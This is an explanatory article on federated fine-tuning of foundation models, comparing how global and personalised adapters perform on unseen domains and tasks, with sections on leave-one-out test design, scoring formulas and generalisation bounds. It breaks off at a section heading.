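# Personalised and global models on unseen domains in federated fine-tuning of foundation models

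## Federated fine-tuning, personalised models and unseen domains

Federated fine-tuning lets several holders of private data adapt one pretrained model together without pooling their data. Each holder, called a client, trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them and returns the result. The model is usually a foundation model, meaning a large language or vision model trained on broad data for others to adapt. The clients may be a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, or many phones. In *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence*, Qiao, Le and colleagues (2025) call the arrangement cross-silo when the clients are organisations and cross-device when they are devices.

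Federated fine-tuning can produce one global model that every client receives, or personalised models, each with some parameters that one client trained and did not share. Personalised models are built to do better on their owners' data, and they tend to. They may or may not also do better on a domain (a source of data with its own distribution) or a task that no client trained on.

In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, to identify problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes. Three annotated collections of notes, MIMIC-III, MTSamples and UTP, stood in for three hospitals. The researchers then tested the resulting global model on notes from the Yale New Haven Health System, which had taken no part in the training. It reached a strict F1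 score of 0.730, compared with 0.397 for the same model before fine-tuning. (F1 balances missed items against false ones, and the strict version counts only exact matches.) A model trained on the pooled notes scored 0.733, so keeping the data apart barely lowered the score. The Yale sample was small, though, with 291 sentences from four patient records.

Not every member gained from a larger federation. The global model scored 0.850 on MIMIC-III when only MIMIC-III and MTSamples took part, but 0.803 after UTP joined. The score from pooled training also fell, from 0.856 to 0.840, so part of the loss comes from mixing unlike notes rather than from federation. A hospital in MIMIC-III's position therefore has a reason to want its own model.

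Yale, joining later, can take either the global model or a model that one of the members has personalised. The comparison at Yale did not include a personalised model. The nearest evidence from the same experiments concerns I2B2, another outside collection, where models trained at a single site scored 0.756 on average and the global model scored 0.852. This is weak evidence about personalised models because they, unlike single-site models, have learned from the other hospitals. A newcomer also cannot easily solve the problem with further training. Yang, Long and colleagues point out in *Bi-level Personalization for Federated Foundation Models* that new users usually bring little data, which makes the trade-off between personalisation and federation more sensitive.

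The training objectives do not settle the matter either. Write $F_k(w)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s data. Global training looks for one $w$, with client weights $p_k$:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w)$$

Personalised training, in the form that Bian, Wang and colleagues, in *FedALT*, give it, looks for a separate $w_k$ for each client:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(w_k)$$

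Neither sum includes a term for Yale, so how either kind of model performs there is a side effect of training and has to be measured.

### One round of FedAvg with adapters

The basic federated algorithm is FedAvg (federated averaging), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed at Google with phones in mind and described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Clients train locally, and the server averages their parameters. In the original form, clients send whole models, which for the eight-billion-parameter Llama means about 30 GB every time a hospital sends or receives it. Federations that work with foundation models therefore nearly always exchange adapters, which are small trainable parts added to a frozen pretrained model.

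The commonest adapter for language models is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Take a weight matrix $W_0$ of the pretrained model, with $l$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $l$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, the number of trainable parameters drops from 16.8 million to about 131,000. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model is identical to the pretrained one before training. In the hospital experiment, the adapters had about 42 million parameters, roughly half a percent of the model.

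One round then runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current global $A$ and $B$ to the clients that take part in the round.
2. Each client $k$ attaches them to its frozen copy of the pretrained model and trains them on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each client sends its new matrices, $A_k$ and $B_k$, back to the server. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the matrices, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

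$$A \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} A_k, \qquad B \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} B_k$$

In these sums, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round. Each new round starts from the latest $A$ and $B$. After the last round, $A$ and $B$ are the trainable part of the global model.

Methods differ in how they weight clients in the average. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, give each client the weight $1/K$, so a small clinic counts as much as a large hospital. For the model that scored 0.730 at Yale, Li and colleagues also raised the weight of clients whose adapters did well on a few validation notes at the server. Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately also introduces an error that averaging whole models does not, because the product of the averages is not the average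 of the products $BA$.

McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate samples and averaged their weights. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random weights, but when they shared a starting point, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated fine-tuning provides a shared starting point because every client begins with the same pretrained model and adapter. FedAvg with LoRA on instructions and their answers is called FedIT, from *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023), and is the usual global baseline in language experiments.

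Image experiments mostly use vision transformers and CLIP. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers together with an extra vector, the classification token, which ends up as a summary of the image. CLIP pairs such an image encoder with a text encoder, and the two are trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. This requires no training on those classes, so CLIP has a useful zero-shot baseline, meaning a score before any federated fine-tuning, and can be tested on classes that no client has ever held.

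*Personalized Federated Learning via Dual-Prompt Optimization and Cross Fusion* (2025) describes prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP by adding learnable vectors to the text, the image or both while the weights of both encoders stay frozen. Clients then exchange only the prompts. Other methods put a bottleneck layer inside the encoders. This layer shrinks the vector with one matrix, applies a simple nonlinearity, expands the vector with a second matrix, and adds the result to the encoder layer's normal output.

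### Three ways to personalise

*A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts adapters into general, personalised and multi-domain ones. Within the personalised group, the location of the private parameters is what matters to a newcomer.

In the simplest method, each client continues training the global adapter locally. The adapter moves further from the global model as it trains, and many methods penalise that distance. In a common form, client $k$ minimises $F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_g \rVert^2$, where $w_g$ is the global adapter. A large $\mu$ keeps the client close to the global model, and $\mu = 0$ removes the penalty. For language models, FedOA (*Federated Adapter on Foundation Models*, 2025) gives each client a personalised adapter with a distance-based penalty. *FOCoOp* (2025) describes a CLIP counterpart, FedPGP, in which each client fits the global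 prompt to its own data through a low-rank change. One baseline in *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation* (2026) directly penalises the distance between a client's prompt and the current global prompt.

A client can also keep two adapters and mix them. In FedALT, the language-model method of Bian and colleagues, client $k$ has an individual LoRA that only it trains, and a frozen "rest-of-world" LoRA, which is the average of everyone else's individual ones. For an input $x$ to a layer, the output is

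$$y = W_0x + \alpha_k(x)\,B^{L}_kA^{L}_k x + \bigl(1-\alpha_k(x)\bigr)\,B^{R}_kA^{R}_k x$$

where $L$ marks the individual LoRA, $R$ the rest-of-world one, and a small private layer computes the weight $\alpha_k(x)$ afresh for each input. The earlier FedDPA fixes the weight in advance. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FLAME*, go further and split the shared side into one adapter from clients with similar tasks and others from each remaining group. For vision, pFedDC, the method of *Dual-Prompt Optimization and Cross Fusion*, fuses a global and a local prompt through cross-attention, an operation that computes how much each part of one prompt should draw on the other.

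The remaining method is to share some parameters and keep the rest on each client. In FedSA-LoRA, for language models, clients send $A$ to the server for averaging and never send $B$. In *BLEND* (Abdisarabshali, Nadimi and colleagues, 2026), which uses CLIP, clients share bottleneck adapters in both encoders, and each keeps one private adapter at the point where CLIP projects the image summary into the space it shares with text. BLEND also mixes general and personalised outputs, with weights of 91% and 9% in the final image vector. *Generalized and Personalized Federated Learning with Black-Box Foundation Models via Orthogonal Transformations* (Kong, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) leaves the foundation model unchanged. Each client learns a private rotation or reflection of the image vectors, and all clients share the classifier applied to the transformed vectors.

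These designs differ in what they can offer a hospital that joins later. When clients fine-tune a global adapter locally, the global version still exists and the newcomer can use it. FedALT never trains a global adapter, although the server could average the individual ones. With FedSA-LoRA, the server holds $A$ but not $B$, and since $B$ starts at zero, a newcomer that has not yet trained gets the plain pretrained model. This may help explain why FedSA-LoRA reached a strict F1 of only 0.298 on the UTP notes when Li and colleagues tested it, against 0.898 for their own method. They suggest that sending a single matrix loses local information, but the Llama model scores 0.256 there with no fine-tuning, and a test without well-trained $B$ matrices would give about the same score. When Talasso, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models*,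 gave each client a single language task, FedSA-LoRA scored 0.554 and FedIT 0.546 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

### Label, style and task

Machine-learning theory often assumes that data are IID, meaning independent draws from a single distribution, but clients' data seldom are. McMahan and colleagues call the data non-IID when the loss on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss on all clients' data. This definition covers at least three situations.

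Clients may hold different labels. Researchers usually simulate this by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how lopsided the mixes are. Abdisarabshali and colleagues set this parameter to 0.01 for ten clients, which leaves most of them with few classes. Clients may instead hold the same labels in different input styles. Kong and colleagues use handwriting from different writers, objects in several image styles, and wildlife pictures from distant places. Or clients may have different tasks, such as summarising dialogues and detecting paraphrases, so that even the form of a right answer differs.

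Data from real hospitals combine all three kinds of difference. In Li and colleagues' datasets, MIMIC-III has nearly twice as many drug mentions as UTP, and its notes are much longer than those in the others. To simulate differences in task, they ran a version of their experiment in which some sites had labels for medical entities but not for the relations between them. Scores fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points for entities and by 2.8 to 5.8 points for relations.

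Results for one kind of difference between clients need not hold for another. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) divided a set of handwritten digits among clients in two ways, by writer and by a Dirichlet draw over labels. The Dirichlet clients differed more in their labels, yet the global model did about as well on new Dirichlet clients as on fresh data from the clients it had trained with. On new writers it did clearly worse. The reason is fairly clear. Under the Dirichlet split, every client's images of a given digit come from the same pool, so a new client differs only in its proportions of each digit, whereas a new writer brings unfamiliar handwriting. Yuan and colleagues tested only global models, so the experiment is not direct evidence about personalisation, but it does show that testing with label skew alone can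 overstate how well a model generalises to new clients.

The effect of sharing is even less predictable when clients have different tasks. Bian and colleagues gave each of eight clients one language task and compared FedIT with clients that trained alone. Sharing helped on coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and paraphrase detection, but hurt on commonsense reasoning and text classification.

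### Four senses of "unseen"

The word "generalisation" is confusing because authors use it for at least four different tests, all on "unseen" data.

The unseen data may belong to another client. Talasso and colleagues speak of generalisation to unseen tasks when a client meets a task that it did not train on but others in the federation did. Oh and Bui call it out-of-domain degradation when client $k$'s model scores far worse on client $j$'s data than on its own. The global model has an advantage on client $j$'s data because it was trained with client $j$'s updates, so outperforming client $k$'s model there is weak evidence about how it would perform on data that no client held.

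The data may come from a new client in a known domain, such as another phone user or writer. This is the normal case with phones, because many or most of them may never take part in training. Yuan and colleagues address it by holding out some clients entirely, for example 20%, and then some of the data of each remaining client. They call the difference in loss between the held-out clients and the participants' held-out data the participation gap. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, bases its bounds on the same division. Yuan and colleagues assume that all clients come from one overall distribution, so a large enough federation would eventually cover new clients too.

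Unseen classes differ from unseen domains, because the test images come from the same dataset as the training images and only the classes are new. Abdisarabshali and colleagues split each image dataset into two halves by class, train on one and report accuracy on the other as "generalization". *FedMGP* (2025) likewise describes a trade-off between fitting the seen classes and still recognising unseen ones.

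Last, a domain or task may be absent from every client's data, so no update reflects it, though the pretraining data may have included something similar. Researchers usually test this by leaving out one domain or one kind of task, training on the others, and comparing the global model's score on the omitted one with the average score of the personalised models. Of the four tests, only this one uses a domain or task that neither kind of model was fine-tuned on.

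Papers do not always distinguish unseen domains from unseen classes or unseen clients. The abstract of *pFedMMA* (Ghiasvand, Alizadeh and Pedarsani, 2025) groups classes with domains when it describes existing methods as "struggling particularly on unseen classes or domains". Kong and colleagues define generalisation as performance on unseen clients, then test on datasets whose clients differ by domain. The Yale notes are also hard to classify. They came from a hospital outside the federation, so they are a new domain if each hospital counts as one, but only a new client if all American clinical notes count as a single domain.

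## How a leave-one-out test is set up and scored

A leave-one-domain-out test uses a dataset already sorted into domains. PACS, a common choice for image models, has 9,991 pictures in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Every domain has the same seven classes (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people), and only the style differs. In the simplest arrangement, each client holds one domain.

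1. Remove domain $i$. None of its data may influence the training or the choice of settings.
2. Start from the pretrained model and run federated fine-tuning on the other $N-1$ domains, once for the global model and once for each personalised method.
3. Score the resulting models on domain $i$. Some researchers also score them on test data that the participating clients held back from training.
4. Return domain $i$ to the federation, remove the next domain, and start again from the pretrained model. Stop when every domain has been out once.

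Each method needs four training runs on PACS, which has four domains, and six on DomainNet, which has six. Kong and colleagues repeat each run with three random seeds, for a total of twelve runs per method on a four-domain dataset. These runs are not independent, because any two PACS runs with different domains left out share two of their three training domains. The spread over seeds is therefore a poor estimate of how much the result would change with a different set of domains.

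### The accuracy matrix and its three scores

The results of all $N$ runs fit in a square matrix, where $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on domain $j$ in the run that left out domain $i$. The diagonal contains the scores on unseen domains, and the other entries are scores on participating ones. *FedCLIP* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports enough to fill in the whole matrix for PACS. Each client trains one small adapter on top of CLIP's image encoder, and the server averages the adapters with FedAvg.

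| Domain left out | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | **96.34** | 97.65 | 99.40 | 86.75 |
| Cartoon | 96.33 | **97.91** | 99.10 | 86.88 |
| Photo | 97.56 | 97.65 | **99.76** | 86.75 |
| Sketch | 97.31 | 97.65 | 99.40 | **85.59** |

Comparing the scores in a column gives a rough idea of how much a domain gained by taking part. The adapter scored about 86.8% on sketches when the sketch client took part and 85.6% when it did not. This small difference is uncertain because the score without the client, on the diagonal, covers all the sketches, while the scores with it cover only the fifth that the client kept for testing.

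Lu and colleagues summarised the matrix in three averages, which they called generalisation, personalisation and comprehensive accuracy. Kong and colleagues later adopted them and wrote them out as formulas:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} a_{i,i}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} a_{i,j}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{i,j}$$

$G$ is the mean of the diagonal entries, $P$ is the mean of the off-diagonal entries, and $C$ is the mean of all entries. For the matrix above, $G$ is 94.90, $P$ is 95.20 and $C$ is 95.13.

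Despite its name, Lu and colleagues' "personalisation" score, $P$, is a global model's score on the participants' data, because all their clients share one adapter. In Kong and colleagues' matrix, $P$ comes from personalised models, one for each participating domain, but the diagonal comes from the aggregated global model, so no personalised model is scored on an unseen domain.

$C$ has a different problem. The matrix has $N$ diagonal entries, which add up to $NG$, and $N(N-1)$ others, which add up to $N(N-1)P$. Dividing the total by $N^2$ gives

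$$C = \frac{G + (N-1)P}{N}$$

With four domains, $G$ has a weight of one quarter in $C$ and $P$ has a weight of three quarters. With six domains, the weight of $G$ drops to one sixth, so a benchmark with more domains gives less weight to the unseen one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that on a four-domain dataset method A has a $G$ of 81 and a $P$ of 84, and method B has a $G$ of 77 and a $P$ of 88. Then $C$ is $(81 + 3 \times 84)/4 = 83.25$ for A and $(77 + 3 \times 88)/4 = 85.25$ for B. Method B scores two points higher on the "comprehensive" score although it is four points worse on unseen domains. B would need a $P$ of only about 85.3 to match A's $C$, so a gain of 1.3 points on familiar domains offsets a loss of four on unseen ones.

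Other averages would rank the two methods differently. The plain mean of $G$ and $P$ is 82.5 for both. *Harmonizing Generalization and Personalization in Federated Prompt Learning* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance, for its tests on unseen classes. The harmonic mean of $G$ and $P$ is 82.5 for A and 82.1 for B. The right weighting depends on how often the model will be used on new domains. Readers interested only in unseen domains can use $G$ and ignore $C$.

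The formula can also help check published tables. Kong and colleagues tested a variant of their method that allows any linear transformation instead of only rotations and reflections. The variant's scores on each of the five datasets fit the formula, but its averages do not. A $G$ of 74.77 and a $P$ of 88.43 should give a $C$ of 85.02, but the table lists 84.24.

### Which model to score on the left-out domain

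The choice of model for step 3 affects what the result means more than any other decision. Researchers have at least four options.

Researchers can score the shared part alone, as Lu and colleagues and Kong and colleagues do. Kong and colleagues score the shared classifier, presumably on unrotated image vectors, since every client's private transformation starts out as the identity. *Global Prompt Refinement with Non-Interfering Attention Masking for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also scores a single global prompt, which the server averages from the clients' prompts and then refines using summaries of their images. *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also uses only global parameters at test time, although each image gets its own prompt. Each client first learns a prompt for its own domain,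 and the clients then train a shared generator that produces a prompt for any given image, including a sketch from an unseen domain.

A score for the shared part is a fair estimate of the performance a new member would get from the model the server sends. It can also show whether training alongside private parameters makes the shared part better or worse, but it doesn't measure how the personalised models would perform on the new domain.

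For that, one has to give each client's personalised model the left-out data and average the scores. Cui and colleagues do this with FedPGP, their low-rank prompt method. Every client trains on its own source domain and then tests its own prompt on the whole of the left-out one. Let $s_i(w)$ be the score of model $w$ on domain $i$, and let the superscript $(-i)$ mark models from the run without domain $i$. With $K$ clients, the held-out gap for that domain is

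$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_i\bigl(w_k^{(-i)}\bigr) - s_i\bigl(w_g^{(-i)}\bigr)$$

where $w_k$ is client $k$'s personalised model and $w_g$ is the global model. A negative gap means that the global model does better on the unseen domain. The matching quantity on familiar data is the local gain, a personalised model's score on its own client's test data minus the global model's score there. If method A above were a global model and method B a set of personalised models scored in this way, the local gain would be +4 on average and the held-out gap −4.

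The gap between personalised and global models isolates the effect of personalisation only if the global model is trained in the same way as the global part of the personalised method. FedOA, the language method in *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models*, trains its global adapter exactly as FedIT does, so the difference between FedOA's personalised models and FedIT is due to personalisation. Cui and colleagues compare FedPGP with PromptFL, which is FedAvg applied to prompts. But FedPGP also pulls its global prompt towards CLIP's handwritten one during training, so if it does better than PromptFL on an unseen domain, the reason could be that pull rather than personalisation. Scoring FedPGP's own global prompt on the left-out domain would separate the two effects.

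Averaging over clients also hides differences between them. Cui and colleagues trained a prompt separately on each domain of Office-Caltech10, a set of object pictures from four sources, without federation. On the left-out Amazon pictures, the prompt from the Caltech client scored 89.0%, the one from the webcam client 19.1%, and the one from the digital SLR client 16.5%. The reported average of 41.5% is best read as the expected score for a new client that picks one of the three prompts at random.

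*Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* recommends the global model for a new client and the personalised model for an existing client that meets a new kind of data. On that view, a new hospital like Yale would never use a member's personalised model, and the held-out gap matters mainly to members whose work changes.

A third option is to mix the clients' models, giving more weight to those that seem to suit each test input. Cui and colleagues mention FedAPT, which uses domain knowledge separately for each test sample. A mixture can outperform every model in it, so a good score does not show that any one personalised model generalises. Mixing may also require clients to share parameters that personalised methods normally keep private.

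The last option is to adapt the model to some data from the new domain before testing it. Researchers call this domain adaptation, as opposed to domain generalisation, and Cui and colleagues cite the example of Fed-DPT, which tunes CLIP's visual and text prompts. The result then depends both on how well the model did before adaptation and on how well it learns from the new data. A fair comparison would give the global and personalised models the same new examples and score both on the rest of that domain's data. The ranking could well differ from the one before adaptation, so one can't be used in place of the other.

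### Clients, settings and baselines

With one client per domain, each personalised model specialises in one style, and differences between clients are also differences between domains. Qi and colleagues instead split each domain at random over three clients, which gives nine clients on Office-Home, where three of the four domains are in training at a time, and fifteen on DomainNet. Clients from the same domain then have nearly the same distribution, so part of what they gain from sharing is more data from their own domain. Each client also has only a third of its domain, which probably makes a personalised model more likely to overfit. A gap measured on held-out domains under one arrangement may therefore not carry over to the other. *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation* includes tests with one and with two clients per domain, but does not leave a domain out.

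The researcher must also decide when to stop training and which hyperparameters to use without relying on the left-out domain. Lu and colleagues divide each participant's data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and choose the model on the validation part. Cui and colleagues train for a fixed 25 rounds. They set the weight of their extra loss term to 1 after experiments on other datasets, so the left-out domains did not influence that choice. *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation*, by contrast, reports the round with the highest average test accuracy for each seed. Doing the same in a leave-one-out test would use the unseen domain as validation data.

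Kong and colleagues tune the learning rate and the structure of the private transformation for each dataset, and these choices can change the score considerably. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from four locations, splitting the transformation into four blocks raised $G$ from 29.6 to 37.9.

Participants' validation data are safe to use for these choices, but they favour settings that fit the participants. A personalised method may therefore end up with stronger local fitting than is best for new domains, and its held-out gap may look worse than it has to. One could reserve another domain for validation instead, but on PACS that would leave only two for training.

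The scores also need something to be compared with. Four baselines answer different questions:

- The zero-shot baseline shows whether fine-tuning helped or harmed the model on the left-out domain.
- The global baseline is FedAvg with the same kind of adapter. Without it there is no held-out gap.
- In the local-only baseline, each client trains alone. It shows whether a personalised model owes anything to the federation.
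- The centralised baseline trains on the participants' pooled data and shows what keeping the data apart costs.

| Study | Clients per domain or task family | Model scored on the left-out part | Zero-shot | Global | Local-only | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Shared adapter | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cui and colleagues | 1 | Personalised prompts, averaged scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
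| Kong and colleagues | 1 | Shared classifier | Yes | Yes | Participating domains only | No |
| Qi and colleagues | 3 | Global prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* | 2 | Personalised adapters, averaged scores | No | Yes | No | Yes |

*FedCLIP* is hard to interpret because it lacks a zero-shot baseline. Lu and colleagues report a $G$ of 94.90 on PACS against 75.04 for FedAvg, but their FedAvg baseline fine-tunes all of CLIP, about 150 million parameters, while FedCLIP trains only an adapter of 530,000. Kong and colleagues later measured 94.36 for the same version of CLIP with no training. Most of the gap between FedCLIP and FedAvg therefore comes from full fine-tuning making CLIP worse, which the adapter avoids.

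A zero-shot score can be wrong. Cui and colleagues report 19.6% for CLIP on Office-Caltech10, which has only ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation* reports 75.9% for a CLIP model of the same size on 31 classes of office objects, also from Amazon, webcam and SLR pictures. The most likely explanation is a mistake in Cui and colleagues' baseline. This does not affect the held-out gap, which does not involve the zero-shot score, but it makes any claim about how much fine-tuning helped on that dataset unreliable.

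Kong and colleagues leave $G$ blank for their local-only baseline because, they say, purely local training produces no general model. This follows from their choice to score only shared parts. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each client's model separately. In *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models*, the federated global model did slightly better on unseen tasks than the centralised one, so the centralised baseline is not always an upper bound.

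### Leaving out a kind of language task

For language models, the same procedure works with tasks in place of domains. A language model can take any task as a written instruction and answer in text, so summarisation and question answering become the same problem with different data. *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* uses this to build a leave-one-task-out test from Flan, a collection of more than 60 language datasets written as instructions. The test has four task families with two datasets each.

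| Task family | Datasets | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | SNLI | Image captions |
| | ANLI | Wikipedia, WikiHow, news, fiction, formal speech |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Film reviews |
| | Sentiment140 | Tweets |
| Paraphrase | MRPC | Newswire |
| | STS-B | Headlines, captions, entailment data |
| Reading comprehension | OpenBookQA | Wikipedia, ConceptNet |
| | ReCoRD | CNN and Daily Mail articles |

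Each client holds one dataset, cut to 1,000 training and 200 test examples. Leaving out the two entailment datasets, for example, leaves six clients with 6,000 training examples in total. After 20 rounds, each client's personalised model is scored on the test examples from both entailment datasets, and the six scores are averaged. The global and centralised baselines are single models, so each has one score. All scores are ROUGE-1, which works for every task but can give partial credit for a wrong answer that shares words with the right one.

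The test has to leave out a whole task family, not just one dataset. SNLI and ANLI, for example, both belong to the entailment family, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so both have to be left out. If only SNLI were left out, the client with ANLI would still train the federation's models on entailment, and a good score on SNLI would show transfer between two datasets for the same task.

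Leaving out a whole task family still leaves some connections between the training data and the unseen task. Paraphrase detection, like entailment, involves judging how two sentences relate. STS-B, in the paraphrase family, also draws partly on captions, as SNLI does, and partly on existing entailment data. A client with this material stays in training when entailment is left out, so the unseen task is probably more familiar in that run than when, say, sentiment is left out.

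The change also differs in kind from the one in PACS. A sketch of a dog has the same correct label as a photograph of one, but a model trained on sentiment and paraphrase has to produce a different form of answer for reading comprehension. It relies more on the pretrained model's existing ability to follow instructions, so a zero-shot baseline is especially useful. The main comparison in *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* lacks one, so its results can show whether personalised models do better or worse than the global model on a new task, but not whether federated fine-tuning improved either of them on it.

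## What theory predicts about personalised models on unseen domains

Leave-one-out tests measure the held-out gap on particular benchmarks, while theory can help explain why the gap appears and how it should grow as clients personalise more strongly. The usual starting point is an upper bound on a model's error on a new domain, equal to its error on the training domains plus a measure of how much the domains differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a well-known version in *A theory of learning from different domains* for a classifier trained on one domain and used in another, such as a spam filter trained on existing users' email and used for a new user.

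### The discrepancy bound

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, treat several training domains at once, as a federation has to. Write $L_k(w)$ for the expected loss of model $w$ on training domain $k$, and $L_{\text{new}}(w)$ for its expected loss on the new domain. The discrepancy between the two is the largest difference in loss that any model in the class can show:

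$$d_k = \sup_{w}\,\bigl|L_k(w) - L_{\text{new}}(w)\bigr|$$

If every model that training could produce does about equally well on both domains, $d_k$ is small. It follows from the definition that $L_{\text{new}}(w) \le L_k(w) + d_k$ for each $k$. Multiplying by client weights $p_k$ that add up to one, and summing, gives

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) \le \sum_k p_k L_k(w) + \sum_k p_k d_k$$

For every model in the class, global or personalised, the risk on the new domain is at most the weighted training risk plus the weighted discrepancy.

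Konstantinov and Lampert's full theorem also accounts for finite data. Let $\hat w$ be the model that minimises the weighted training loss, and let client $k$ have $n_k$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\hat w) \le \min_w L_{\text{new}}(w) + 2\sum_k p_k d_k + 4\sum_k p_k C_k + 6M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k \tfrac{p_k^2}{n_k}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $C_k$ measures how easily the model class can fit random noise on $n_k$ examples.

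Global and local training are both special cases. Global training on $K$ equal clients sets every $p_k$ to $1/K$, and local training puts all the weight on one client. Averaged over the clients, the discrepancy and noise-fitting terms are the same in both cases. With $n$ examples per client, the last term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Kn}$ for the global model and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a local one. The bound is therefore lower for the global model only because it is trained on more data.

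The bound is also too loose to distinguish two models whose accuracies differ by a few points. With six clients holding 1,000 examples each, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.11 for the global model and 0.28 for a local one.

Averaging the separate discrepancies does not capture one advantage of mixing domains. Suppose that, for every model, the loss on the new domain lies halfway between the losses on two training domains. Both discrepancies may be large, but an equal mixture of the two domains has a discrepancy of zero. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives a bound that uses the distance from the new domain to the weighted mixture, but adds a term for the largest divergence between any two training domains. The paper also separates differences in the inputs from differences in the labels for a given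 input. Sketches and photographs of dogs, for example, differ mainly in the inputs.

Nobody can compute these bounds before seeing data from the new domain. Estimating $d_k$ requires labelled examples from that domain. Ben-David and colleagues' divergence requires only unlabelled examples, which are used to train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. But their bound also includes the combined error of the best single model on both domains, and estimating that requires labels. If no model does well on both domains, training on the first cannot be expected to produce a good model for the second.

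### The two theorems of FedOA

*Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* builds on Konstantinov and Lampert's bound to argue that the averaged global model "inherently retains" its ability to generalise out of distribution. The argument splits the model into an encoder, which turns an input into a feature vector $z$, and a head, which turns features into an output. It then makes two assumptions:

- There is an encoder for which the expected label, given $z$, is the same in every domain, including unseen ones.
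- The pretrained head, which stays fixed during tuning, is optimal for every task.

Global training then only has to learn the encoder. By the first theorem, it learns these invariant features and the discrepancy goes to zero.

The conclusion does not follow from the assumptions, because an invariant encoder may exist without training finding it, and FedAvg's objective has no term that encourages invariance. The second assumption is just as strong. Adapter methods freeze the head to save parameters, which does not show that the head is optimal for an unseen task.

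A discrepancy between two domains can remain even with an invariant encoder. Suppose the encoder sorts inputs into clear ones, whose label is certain, and ambiguous ones, whose label is equally likely to be either of two classes. If this holds in both domains, the features are invariant. But if 10% of the inputs are ambiguous in one domain and 90% in the other, the best possible error is 5% in the first and 45% in the second, so the discrepancy is at least 0.40.

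The argument also works for any choice of client weights, including one that puts all the weight on a single client. If it were sound, a model that one client trained alone would generalise too, so the theorem cannot explain why averaging would help.

The second theorem concerns personalised models. Let $\Phi_k$ be client $k$'s encoder and $\Phi_g$ the global one. The theorem adds one term to the global model's bound:

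$$M \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\bigl[D\bigl(\Phi_k(x), \Phi_g(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is a distance between feature vectors. The term is never negative, so the personalised model always has the weaker guarantee. It could still do better than the global model, because the proof uses the distance to limit how far the two models' risks can differ in either direction. If the global model's risk on the new domain is 0.30 and the distance term is 0.10, the personalised model's risk could be between 0.20 and 0.40.

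The proof of this step has a gap. It relies only on the loss being at most $M$, but the loss can jump from 0 to $M$ between two feature vectors that lie very close together on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The step holds with a constant $c$ in place of $M$ if the loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance between features. This version needs neither of the two assumptions above.

The theorem uses the distance on inputs from the new domain, but FedOA's training penalises the distance on the client's own inputs. A client's encoder may therefore match the global one on the client's photographs but differ from it on sketches from the new domain.

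FedOA's version of the bound also has $p_k$ in the last term where Konstantinov and Lampert have $p_k^2$. With equal clients, that term no longer shrinks as the federation grows, so the global model loses the one advantage the original bound gives it.

### A worked model of partial personalisation

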